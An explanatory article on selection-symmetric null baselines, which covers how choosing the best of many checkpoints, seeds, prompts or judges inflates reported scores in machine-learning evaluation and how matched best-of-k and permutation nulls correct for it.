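# Selection-symmetric null baselines: fair comparisons for trained models and chosen checkpoints

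## Choosing the best result and the comparison it needs

A selection-symmetric null baseline is a standard of comparison for a result that researchers picked because it was the best of several. Researchers save a machine-learning model at different points in training, repeat the training, vary the settings, and then usually publish the top score, which is partly due to luck. To judge whether the training had an effect, readers need to know how high the top score would have been if it had none. The baseline estimates this by taking the best of as many no-effect results as there were real ones.

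Suppose a team fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further, on a fairly small set of examples) to admit uncertainty instead of guessing. The team saves 20 copies of the model during training, tests each on the same 200 prompts, and reports the copy that admits uncertainty most often. The original model admits uncertainty on 10% of such prompts. Comparing the best copy's result with that 10% is unfair, because the team had 20 chances to get a high score from the fine-tuned copies and only one from the original model.

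### The basic terms

Each saved copy is a checkpoint, which records the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one moment. Twenty checkpoints is an ordinary number. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 fine-tuning runs on mathematics and commonsense questions, each with 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. Within a run, the best checkpoint typically scored 3.5 percentage points above the worst.

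A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the training examples, so the same recipe with a different seed gives a different model. A candidate is any option from which the team picked its reported result. In the example, the candidates are the 20 checkpoints. If the team had also trained with other seeds, the checkpoints from all those runs would be candidates too, even if the paper showed only one run.

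The null hypothesis is that the claimed effect does not exist. Here, that means fine-tuning left the rate of admissions at 10% in every checkpoint. The 20 measured scores would still differ under this hypothesis, because the 200 prompts are only a sample of those the team might have written. A checkpoint with a true rate of 10% will score slightly higher on one set of prompts and lower on another. The null distribution is the spread of values the reported number would take if the null hypothesis were true, and a draw is a single value from it.

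The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a value at least as high as the one the team reported. The team estimates it by generating many draws from the null distribution and calculating the share that reach its score. Many researchers conventionally report an effect when the p-value is below 5%. The false-positive rate (or Type I error rate) is how often a test reports an effect when there is none. With that threshold, it should be no higher than 5%, but only if the null distribution is correct. If the distribution is too low, lucky scores get p-values that are too small and false positives become more frequent, which readers can't detect from the published p-value alone.

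### Best of k against best of k

Suppose the team compares its best checkpoint's score with the scores that a single checkpoint with a true rate of 10% might get. Those scores form an unselected null, which is a null distribution that leaves out the selection step used to produce the reported result. The team reported the highest of 20 scores, and even if all 20 checkpoints had a true rate of 10%, the highest score would almost always be above 10%.

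If the reported result is the best of k candidates, each draw from the null distribution must also be the best of k. In the example, each draw is the highest of 20 no-effect scores. Many such draws make up a selection-symmetric null. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) applies the same idea to prompt selection, comparing the most accurate of many prompts with the most accurate of equally many random guessers.

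A winner's measured score tends to exceed its true value because the winner was chosen for scoring high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arises when language models compete on a leaderboard. Each model's score, taken alone, is right on average. Selecting the highest score introduces the error, so an ordinary error bar around the winner does not account for it.

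Selection can pick up real differences between checkpoints as well as luck in measurement, so choosing the best one can produce a better model. But suppose that fine-tuning on any text raises the rate of admitting uncertainty in some checkpoints and lowers it in others. The best of 20 would then really admit uncertainty on more than 10% of prompts, including new ones, even though the team's examples about uncertainty had contributed nothing. To detect this, the team needs to compare the treated arm, the models that receive the training under study, with a control arm of models trained in the same way but without those examples. It must pick the best checkpoint in both arms. Matching the number of candidates is not always enough, because 20 neighbouring checkpoints from one run resemble each other far more than 20 separate models would.

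### The score for choosing and the score for reporting

The selection statistic is the score researchers use to choose the winner, and the reported statistic is the score they publish for it. In the example, both are the share of admissions on the 200 prompts, so any luck that helped the winner get chosen also raises the published score.

Researchers often choose a winner on one set of data and report its score on another. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, a study of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity while it runs. A language model processes text in successive layers, so steering it requires choosing a layer at which to add the vector and a strength by which to multiply it. Their full search covered 22 layers and 5 strengths, or 110 candidates for each behaviour. They chose the candidate with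 the highest accuracy on 50 validation questions and reported its accuracy on 50 held-out questions, which played no part in training or in choosing the winner. With so many candidates and so few validation questions, some settings were bound to look good on the validation set by luck, and the held-out questions kept that luck out of the reported accuracy.

The selection statistic and the reported statistic can also measure different things. Many teams choose a checkpoint by its validation loss, which measures how little probability the model assigns to the correct answers, and then report how many answers it gets right. In the runs that Chang and colleagues examined, the checkpoints with the lowest loss of this kind were on average 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last checkpoint of the same run, which requires no selection. So picking the "best of 31" does not always inflate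 the reported score. The effect depends on how far chance errors in the selection statistic carry over into the reported one. A null draw therefore has to repeat both steps, picking a winner by the selection statistic and then recording the reported statistic for that winner.

### Names for the idea, and its history

"Selection-symmetric" is a descriptive label, and researchers have used several others. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) uses the terms "selection-aware" test and "analysis-matched" null for models that predict a person's mental health from wrist or phone sensors. Alve shuffles the health labels among the participants and reruns the whole analysis after every shuffle, including the choice between candidate models. This relies on exchangeability, the condition that swapping labels between people leaves the probabilities unchanged if there is no effect.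 Shuffling the labels only after choosing a model would test whether that particular model beats chance, which Alve points out is different from testing the result of a search.

Researchers who measure how similarly two neural networks represent the same inputs commonly compare every pair of layers and report the highest similarity, since nobody knows in advance which layers correspond. Deeper networks offer more pairs, so the maximum tends to rise with depth even between unrelated networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffle to break the link between the two networks' inputs, and take the maximum over all layer pairs again after each shuffle. They call this calibration "aggregation-aware" and trace it to the "maxT" procedures that Westfall and Young described in 1993. "Max-statistic null" is another name from that tradition. *What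 Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same calibration to further measures of similarity. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses the term "selection-matched null" for a test that swaps labels within matched pairs in both the selection data and the evaluation data.

Neuroscientists ran into the problem earlier and called it circular analysis. In 2009 Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warned against "double dipping", the use of one data set both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. They selected voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain, using all their data, and then split the data into a training half and a test half. When they fed random numbers through this procedure, it still "decoded" what a person was seeing or doing with over 90% accuracy,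 where guessing gives 50%. When they selected the voxels from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers that five prominent journals published in 2008, though they did not think that all of those papers' main claims were wrong. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, applies the word "circular" more broadly, to studies that present existing knowledge as new discovery, and estimates that the problem affected over three thousand studies in that field within a decade.

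### Where choice enters

A team that evaluates a trained behaviour has many things to choose besides the checkpoint, and the most obvious is the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran a fine-tuning recipe and changed only the seed, which set the starting values of some of the trained weights and the order of the data. The scores varied between runs about twice as much as the sampling error that papers usually quote would suggest. The paper describes this spread as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all", which makes it a suitable null for a single reported run. Someone who reports the best of five seeds needs to compare it with the best of five draws from that distribution.

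Seeds also affect safety-related behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on groups of five models fine-tuned with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, the same recipe gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness above the base model's level in every case, but a researcher free to pick the seed could have made the increase look smaller or larger.

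Steering also requires choosing a layer and a strength. Hundia and colleagues note that the best layer often changes with the behaviour and the model, so researchers have to repeat the search for each new case. To save computing time, they ranked the layers by how cleanly the training examples separated at each one, which requires no steered runs, and tried only the top three. This cut the search from 110 runs to 15 and typically kept 97% of the improvement on multiple-choice questions. Trying fewer candidates also reduces how much luck can inflate the best result.

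The wording of the prompt is another choice, and it is easy to vary. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison, with about 40 sensible prompts for each of 11 tasks. For most of the models, the officially reported scores tended to lie above the median over those prompts, though some official scores lay far below it. They call the selective reporting of a favourable prompt "prompt hacking", and add that it need not be deliberate, because a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development.

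Then the team has to decide which replies count as admitting uncertainty. With thousands of replies to grade, researchers often leave this to a judge, a second language model with grading instructions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared 60 judge designs on 600 answers to hard questions. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy rarely changed much with the design. But their leniency, defined as the share of a judge's errors that come from accepting a wrong answer, shifted by up to 56.1 percentage points when the researchers switched the judge model. Judges this accurate make few errors, so the switch would hardly change a total on clear cases. Admissions of uncertainty are often unclear ("probably, but check"), though, and design choices mattered more on ambiguous items. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026)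 holds the models' responses fixed and varies only the judge to test whether a reported result still holds.

The team could also vary the metric by counting every hedge, counting only a plain "I don't know", or grading each reply on a scale. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) lists choices open to researchers who study AI behaviour, including testing many metrics and reporting the best one, switching model versions, and retrying failed responses.

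Pass@k, one of the metrics on Vaccaro's list, counts a prompt as a success if at least one of k answers sampled for it succeeds, so it effectively chooses the best answer. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the team sampled ten answers per prompt from the fine-tuned model and one from the original, the fine-tuned model would appear to admit uncertainty more often even if the two models were identical. A fair null must therefore make the same choice from the same number of answers per prompt.

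These choices multiply into many possible designs. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The tests covered 2,430 defensible combinations of model, prompt framing, question and other settings. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, the reverse of anchoring, to above 1. A researcher could have published any one of these results without mentioning the other combinations. Vaccaro therefore proposes a registration form on which researchers state how many prompts and which models they tried before settling on a design. Without that record, nobody outside the team can tell how many candidates the null should include.

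## How much the best of several candidates gains by chance

A reader who knows how many candidates a team tried can estimate how much chance adds to the best score. The gain rises slowly with the number of candidates and in direct proportion to the noise in each score. It shrinks when the candidates make the same errors, and it almost disappears when one candidate really is far better than the rest.

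### The expected maximum

Suppose that k candidates have the same true value and that each measured score misses it by a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), whose standard deviation is the standard error of a single score. On average, the best score then exceeds the true value by

c_k × standard error,

where c_k is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

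The largest draw lies below some number x only if all k draws do. One draw does so with probability Φ(x), so all k do with probability Φ(x)^k. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging x over that density gives

c_k = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general version that also covers the second-largest draw, the third-largest and so on. In a University of Washington table of the results, c_k is 0.56 for 2 candidates, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.04 for 30.

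The growth is slow because the bell curve has thin tails. The chance that a draw exceeds x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so the largest of k draws should lie near the point where k × e^(−x²/2) equals 1, which is x = √(2 ln k). This formula describes the growth well but overestimates the maximum. For 20 candidates it gives 2.45 instead of 1.87, and the gap closes slowly as k increases. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, gives an example with 2,981 candidates, where the formula yields 4.0 standard errors and the exact value is about 3.5.

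Doubling the candidates from 10 to 20 raises the gain from chance by only a fifth. Hundia and colleagues used a shortcut for steering that cut the search from 110 settings to 15, which would lower the expected gain by about a third if the errors were independent. Better measurement helps more, since using four times as many prompts halves both the standard error and the gain.

### Twenty checkpoints of an unchanged model

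If fine-tuning had changed nothing for the team that saved 20 checkpoints, every checkpoint would have a true rate of 10%. On 200 prompts, the standard error of one score is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.87 gives 4.0 points. If the errors are independent, the team should expect its best checkpoint to admit uncertainty on about 14% of the prompts, or 28 instead of 20.

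A score of 14% is 1.89 standard errors above 10%. By the normal approximation, a single unchanged checkpoint scores at least that high with probability 0.0297, so a comparison with one draw gives a p-value below the usual 5% threshold. But the probability that at least one of 20 unchanged checkpoints scores that high is 1 − (1 − 0.0297)^20, or 0.45, so 14% is an ordinary result for the best of 20.

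The normal curve is a rough fit here because admissions are whole numbers and their distribution has a longer upper tail when the rate is low. The exact binomial calculation adds up the probabilities of getting 28 or more admissions. It gives a p-value of 0.043 against one checkpoint and 0.59 against the best of 20, and it puts the expected best score at 14.1%. The same arithmetic gives exact results for models that guess at random. To keep its false-positive rate at or below 5%, the team would need 28 admissions from a single checkpoint but 34, or 17%, from the best of 20. If it applied the cutoff of 28 to its best checkpoint, it would report an effect in 59% of the studies where there was none.

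Repeating the study would not expose the mistake, because the largest of 20 independent draws varies less than a single draw, by about 1.1 points instead of 2.1. A second team that trained and chose in the same way would probably also report something near 14%. Biau points out that two such teams would agree on the number but would have only a 1/k chance, here 5%, of picking the same candidate. Agreement between studies that each searched for the best result is therefore weak evidence that the result is right.

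### Candidates that share their errors

Twenty checkpoints from one run rarely have independent errors. Biau models the dependence by splitting each candidate's error into a part common to all candidates and a part of its own:

error = standard error × (√r × common part + √(1−r) × own part).

Both parts are draws from the standard bell curve, and r is the correlation between any two candidates' errors. The common part raises or lowers every score equally, so picking the highest score cannot exploit it. Only the candidates' own parts compete, and the expected gain becomes

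√(1−r) × c_k × standard error.

A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain. For the 20 unchanged checkpoints, the normal approximation gives these values:

| Correlation between errors | Expected best score | Chance that the best score reaches 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 12.8% | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 12.0% | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 11.3% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.03 |

At a correlation of 1, all the scores are identical, so picking the best gains nothing. But even at 0.9, the best of 20 checkpoints reaches 14% three times as often as a single checkpoint, so high correlation does not justify using an unselected null.

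Checkpoints from one run have correlated errors mainly because the team scores them on the same prompts. If the 200 prompts happen to include unusually many obscure questions, every checkpoint admits uncertainty more often. Suppose each prompt has its own probability of drawing an admission, and this probability is the same for every unchanged checkpoint. The correlation is then the variance of that probability across prompts, divided by 0.1 × 0.9. It ranges from 0, if every prompt has the same 10% chance, to 1, if one prompt in ten always draws an admission and the others never do.

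*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the randomness in a model's answers. Checkpoints that training has not changed share all their data noise, so the best-scoring one gains only from prediction noise, which the team can reduce by sampling several answers per question. Checkpoints that training has changed share less data noise because they also differ in which questions are hard for them.

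According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), scores on individual questions probably correlate even between unrelated models. Direct measurements support this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when models made rough estimates of unknown quantities (Fermi estimation), the errors of two answers correlated at 0.906 if they came from the same model and 0.591 if they came from different models. For forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. Checkpoints of one run have the same developer and architecture.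 Errors in estimates and forecasts are only a rough guide to errors in a rate of admissions. If the same correlations applied, 0.906, 0.77 and 0.591 would reduce the gain to 31%, 48% and 64% of what it would be with independent errors.

Candidates are also correlated when they are combinations of the same few decisions. Ten yes-or-no decisions about an analysis produce 1,024 possible analyses, but two that differ in a single decision have nearly the same error. In a simple model where every decision carries equal weight, Biau derives a gain of √(2 × 10 / π), or 2.5 standard errors. The best of about 100 independent candidates would gain as much, and the best of 1,024 would gain 3.2. The nominal count can still set an upper limit on the gain. For the best match between the layers of two networks, Gröger and colleagues derive a limit that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number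 of layer pairs, however the pairs depend on one another.

### Choosing by one score and reporting another

When a team chooses by one score, such as validation loss, and reports another, Biau calls this selection on a proxy. Let ρ be the correlation between a candidate's selection score and the error in its reported score. With independent candidates, the winner's selection score lies c_k standard deviations above average, and each of those carries ρ standard errors into the reported score. The expected inflation is

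ρ × c_k × standard error.

With ρ = 1, the team again chooses and reports the same score, and the best unchanged checkpoint gains the full 4 points. With ρ = 0.3, it gains 1.2 points and scores about 11.2%. If the team reports the winner's score on fresh prompts unrelated to the selection, ρ is 0 and the inflation disappears.

Inflation depends on how strongly the selection score correlates with the error, not on how closely it tracks true quality. A weak correlation with the error can still cause substantial inflation in a very large search, because c_k has no upper limit. But c_k grows so slowly that at ρ = 0.1 even 1,000 independent candidates add only a third of a standard error. The formula covers only the gain from luck. A poor proxy can also lead a team to choose a checkpoint that is actually worse, as validation loss did in the runs that Chang and colleagues examined.

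### How much of a winner's lead is real

Fine-tuning usually changes a model, so the checkpoints' true rates usually differ. Let T be the variance of the true rates and S the variance of the noise that the checkpoints do not share. Measured scores then vary around their average with variance T + S. If the true rates and the noise are both normally distributed, a candidate's expected true lead over the average is T/(T + S) times its measured lead, and the rest is due to chance. This holds for the winner too, because the team chose it only by its measured score.

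Suppose the noise again has a standard deviation of 2.1 points and the true rates vary by the same amount. The standard deviation of the measured scores is then 3.0 points, and the best of 20 leads the average by 1.87 × 3.0, or 5.6 points, half of which is real. If the true variance is three times the noise variance, the lead grows to 7.9 points, of which 5.9 are real and 2.0 are luck. Luck added 4.0 points when there were no real differences. It adds less as the true rates differ more, because noise less often determines which candidate scores highest.

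To apply this split, a team needs to estimate T and S separately, but the spread between checkpoints mixes them. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a question-answering benchmark, had a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models. Thirty independent draws span about 4.1 standard deviations on average, so this range corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points. That figure includes any real differences between the checkpoints but excludes errors common to all of them, which do not spread the scores apart.

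Heineman and colleagues also compared the spread of scores among models (the signal) with the spread among late checkpoints of a single model (the noise). They ranked 25 sets of training data by the scores of small models and checked whether the ranking held for larger ones. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise correlated at 0.79 with how often the ranking held, while signal or noise alone predicted this poorly. A noisy benchmark can still identify the better candidate if the candidates differ enough.

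Subtracting the gain expected under the null from a real winner's score can badly underestimate the winner's true rate. Suppose that 19 checkpoints have a true rate of 10% and one has a true rate of 20%. With independent errors, the better checkpoint wins about 97% of the time, and the winning score averages 20.0%. Subtracting the 4 points that the best of 20 unchanged checkpoints would gain lowers this to 16%. Those 4 points assume 20 equal checkpoints, but here 19 of them rarely score close to the best one. The null distribution is still the right one for the test, because the best of 20 unchanged checkpoints would reach 20% only about 3 times in 10,000, but estimating the size of the effect takes a different method.

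*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a confidence interval for the winner that focuses on the candidates near the top and largely ignores those too far behind to have won by luck. When all candidates are equal, the interval makes the full correction for their number, and as the winner's lead grows, it approaches the ordinary uncorrected interval. It is valid however the candidates are correlated.

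The right correction depends on what the team wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the gap between the winner's score and the winner's true value from the gap between that score and the best candidate's true value. In the example with one better checkpoint, these gaps average about 0.3 and 0.03 points. The difference of 0.27 is the regret, the average loss from sometimes picking the wrong checkpoint. The paper's simulations of two-treatment experiments compared the winner's uncorrected score with several corrections. The uncorrected score had the least bias when the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations, while cross-fitting did best when they did not differ. Cross-fitting means picking the winner on one part of the data, scoring it on another and then swapping the parts.

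### Similar models and reused test sets

By 2019, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, and theory suggested that this reuse could have badly inflated the scores. Yet when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, accuracy fell but the better models stayed ahead. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation. If two models get mostly the same images right and wrong, a test set that overstates the accuracy of one also overstates the accuracy of the other, so picking the better of the two gains little by chance.

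Among 66 ImageNet models compared in pairs, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average, whereas independent errors would give 62%. For equally accurate models, this corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.6, which lowers the expected gain from picking the best by a bit over a third. Networks from an automated search on CIFAR-10 agreed on 97.5% of images, but with an accuracy of about 97% they would agree on 94% by chance. Their correlation is therefore also about 0.6.

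ImageNet's large test set was probably a stronger protection against chance gains than the similarity between models. It has 50,000 images, so an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of only 0.19 points. The best of 66 equally good models would gain less than half a point by chance if their errors were independent, and about 0.3 points if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. On the 200 prompts of the running example, the same correlation would reduce the gain by the same proportion, but the best candidate would still gain several points by chance.

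Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the inflation by training 36,000 models. They ran 30 repeats for each of the 40 combinations of 8 architectures and 5 benchmarks. In each repeat, they drew 30 random settings (including the learning rate and the seed), chose one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set. Choosing on the test set added 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language benchmark with far fewer examples. In 35 of the 40 combinations, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs.

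Choosing every architecture's settings on the test set led one architecture to overtake a rival in only 2 of the 40 cases. Choosing only one architecture's settings this way led it to overtake a rival in 18. The inflation was nearly equal for all the architectures, so it cancelled when they were all treated the same way. This is good evidence for matching the selection on both sides of a comparison. It is weaker evidence that the inflation is harmless, because averaging over many runs removes random variation but not bias.

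In these calculations and experiments, teams prepare all their candidates before seeing any test scores. A developer who reacts to each score can gain more by combining many slightly lucky candidates than by picking the luckiest one. Mania and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the bias then grows as √(k/n) for n test items, compared with √(ln k / n) without such feedback. Blum and Hardt argued in 2015 that developers mostly respond to clear new records, so most scores never influence later models.

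In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) argue that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several criteria, because many more submissions are the best under some weighting of them. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with random "routers", each of which sends every prompt to one of two models, and used the feedback to combine the routers by majority vote. In one version, they received feedback on each submission unless an earlier one had matched or beaten it on all tasks. In 95% of trials, the final router came first on the reused test items but not on held-out items. When they received feedback only on submissions that set a new overall record, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. An automated loop that rewrites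 a prompt after every score comes closer to these conditions than a team that tests 20 saved checkpoints once.

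## What a null distribution must match

The calculations so far assume that scores are normally distributed and that the correlation between their errors is known. A researcher who can shuffle labels and rerun the whole analysis needs neither assumption, however complicated the analysis is.

### Why rerunning the whole procedure works

In Alve's studies, each participant has a sensor record and a health label. Let A stand for the complete procedure that turns records and labels into one reported number. It includes every step that uses the labels: fitting models, tuning their settings, choosing between candidates and scoring the winner. The researcher applies A to the real labels to get a result T₀, shuffles the labels among the participants B times, applies A afresh after each shuffle, and calculates

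p = (1 + number of shuffled results that equal or exceed T₀) / (B + 1).

Alve shows that this p-value is valid if the labels are exchangeable when there is no effect, and if A is the same fixed procedure for the real labels and every shuffle. Under these conditions, when there is no effect, the probability that p is at or below a threshold α is at most α.

1. Take the records as given, along with the number of labels of each kind. By exchangeability, every arrangement of those labels over the participants is equally probable. The real labelling is one such arrangement.
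2. A random shuffle also produces every arrangement with equal probability, whatever the real labels were. The real labelling and the B shuffled ones are therefore B + 1 independent draws from the same distribution.
3. Applying the same procedure to each labelling gives B + 1 results that also share one distribution. T₀ is no more likely to be high than any of the others.
4. If no two results are equal, T₀ is equally likely to take any rank from first to last. For p to be at most α, T₀ must rank among the top α(B + 1) results, which happens with probability at most α. The formula counts ties against the real result, so they can only make the test stricter.

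With 99 shuffles, for example, p is at most 5% only if the real result is among the top five of the 100 results. The 1 in the formula counts the real labelling. Without it, a result that beat all 99 shuffles would get an impossible p-value of zero.

The proof makes no assumption about what A does. *DOMIC* (2026) points out that the argument holds for any statistic, and that the procedure may use its own random numbers as long as they are independent of the data. *Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests* (2026) proves a version for a test that selects over K scores. The real result's rank is uniform regardless of how the K scores depend on one another, because each null data set goes through the same selection.

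If the researcher shuffles only after picking a winner, step 3 fails because T₀ comes from a search that the shuffled results did not go through.

The proof can also fail if the test uses only some of the possible shuffles. Some researchers have used only "balanced" shuffles, in which the new treatment group takes half its members from each original group. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) shows with a small example why such restrictions can produce too many false positives. Four numbers are drawn from the same bell curve, and the statistic is the sum of the first two. The test uses only the original arrangement and two others that swap the first pair with the second. Both swaps give the sum of the last two numbers, so p equals 1/3 whenever the first pair has the larger sum. That happens half the time, but a valid p-value would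 be that low at most a third of the time. Drawing from all arrangements avoids the problem. A restricted set is also valid if the experimenter assigned the treatment by drawing at random from that same set.

### A simulation with the search left out

Alve simulated studies with no effect to measure what happens when the search stays outside the null. Each simulated participant contributed 8 to 30 stretches of sensor data with 12 features, and stretches from the same person resembled each other. About 42% of the participants had the positive label, which had no connection with the features. With 40 participants and a 5% threshold, the false-positive rates were:

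| Candidates | Shuffling only after choosing the winner | Repeating the search after every shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 0.240 | 0.040 |

With only one candidate, leaving the search out of the null distribution makes no difference because there is nothing to choose. With eight, it produces about five times as many false positives as the threshold allows. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive participant above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). Repeating the search raised the 95th percentile of the null distribution from 0.667 to 0.719, so when the search was left out, real results between those values became false positives.

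Each row has only 25 to 30 simulated studies. The rate of 0.240 is six false positives in 25, with an exact 95% interval of about 9% to 45%, which excludes the intended 5%. The difference at four candidates is three false positives against one, which could easily be chance. Alve therefore draws conclusions about the order of the methods, not their exact rates.

The omission matters most for borderline results. In a real study of 55 people who wore wrist sensors, Alve's model reached an AUROC of 0.928, far above both null distributions. In a comparison with 23 shuffles, both methods gave a p-value of 0.042, the lowest possible with that many shuffles.

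### What has to match

A null that reruns A automatically matches every part of A. Researchers who build a null with a shortcut have to match those parts one by one: the number of candidates, the dependence between them, the selection statistic, the stopping rule, the refitting of anything fitted, the sample size and the items scored. Alve's simulation shows what happens when the number of candidates doesn't match.

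A null with the right number of candidates can still have the wrong dependence between them. Suppose the errors of the 20 unchanged checkpoints correlate at 0.9. A null made of 20 independent scores puts the cutoff for a 5% false-positive rate at 15.9% by the normal approximation (the exact figure is 17%). With the right correlation, the cutoff would be 14.6%. The higher cutoff reduces the false-positive rate to about 1%, but the team misses real effects. The reverse mismatch is more dangerous. If the real candidates' errors are independent but the null's correlate at 0.9, the 14.6% cutoff produces false positives in about a quarter of studies.

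For the selection statistic, the clearest failure comes from research on image classifiers that route their computation, for example by choosing which of several sub-networks processes an image. To test whether the routing reveals errors that the classifier's outputs do not, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts whether the classifier is right, and check whether it improves when it receives the routing as well as the outputs. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) audited this method under an exact null. It replaced the real right-or-wrong labels with labels drawn at random according to the classifier's confidence alone, so the routing could not add any information. When a small neural-network probe received the routing as well as the confidence, the comparison with a confidence-only probe still showed a gain in 308 of 600 evaluations.

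The false gains came from how the checkpoint was chosen. The standard software kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, but the researchers scored the probes mainly by log loss, which penalises a probe for assigning a low probability to the actual outcome. To test whether this mismatch mattered, they trained every probe for 100 passes over the data and chose a checkpoint from each run twice, once by accuracy and once by log loss. Choosing by accuracy gave false gains in 50 of 120 evaluations, and choosing by log loss gave none. In a separately written version of the probe, the counts were 83 and 0. Replacing the routing with random noise gave 80 and 0, so the routing did not cause the false gains.

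Accuracy depends only on which side of the decision threshold a probe's probabilities fall, not on how good those probabilities are. Selecting checkpoints by accuracy gave a confidence-only probe trained for 18 passes on average, while selecting by log loss would have given one trained for 56. For the probe with routing, the averages were 37 and 42. The confidence-only baseline was therefore undertrained, and the resulting difference was attributed to routing.

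Both probes had followed the same selection rule, so sharing a rule does not guarantee a fair comparison of their losses. A permutation test is more robust. If the real and shuffled routing go through the same flawed selection, the flaw affects all the results alike and their ranks remain valid. This holds for any fixed selection rule, provided researchers shuffle the routing according to its true distribution given the outputs. Liang and colleagues had to estimate that distribution, so they measured the false-positive rate instead of assuming it. Their test falsely detected information in the routing in 59 of 3,840 evaluations.

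The stopping rule matters because a team that can stop whenever the result looks good has more chances to succeed. If it applies a two-sided test with a 5% threshold after each of five equal batches of prompts, and stops at the first significant result, its false-positive rate is about 14%. The medical benchmark *AusClinBench* (2026) has no fixed maximum number of questions, and its verdict on current models depends on whether the leading model's whole confidence interval lies above or below a pass mark. Its documentation acknowledges that checking the verdict repeatedly as questions are added would inflate the error, and that the rule doesn't correct for the leader being the highest of 28 noisy scores. A null for this verdict would have to add questions in the same steps, pick the leader again at each step and stop by the same rule.

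A null must also refit whatever the researcher fitted to the data. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, studied a test for whether a model saw benchmark questions during training (contamination). The test trains a probe on the model's internal activity to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions that the model has probably not seen. In simulations without contamination, resampling the questions while keeping the fitted probe fixed gave false-positive rates of 3.0% to 8.7%, while shuffling the labels and refitting the probe gave 2.0% to 2.5%. Alve likewise found higher rates from resampling the participants' finished scores (10% to 17%) than from rerunning the analysis on shuffled labels (2.5% to 10%).

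The same problem can affect an axis fitted to a language model's activations. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) looks for a direction in these activations that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. Shuffling the labels while keeping the fitted axis gives strong evidence for the ordering, but rebuilding the axis from the shuffled labels gives weaker evidence because the null then includes the freedom to choose an axis. In one test, *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) correctly repeats its classifier tuning inside each of 1,000 shuffles.

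Even the way researchers divide the data may depend on the labels. Alve split the participants into groups with similar shares of positive labels, and at first kept those groups fixed while shuffling the labels. The null distribution's mean was then 0.471, below the 0.5 that guessing should give, which made real results look more significant than they were. Dividing the participants again after each shuffle brought the mean close to 0.5.

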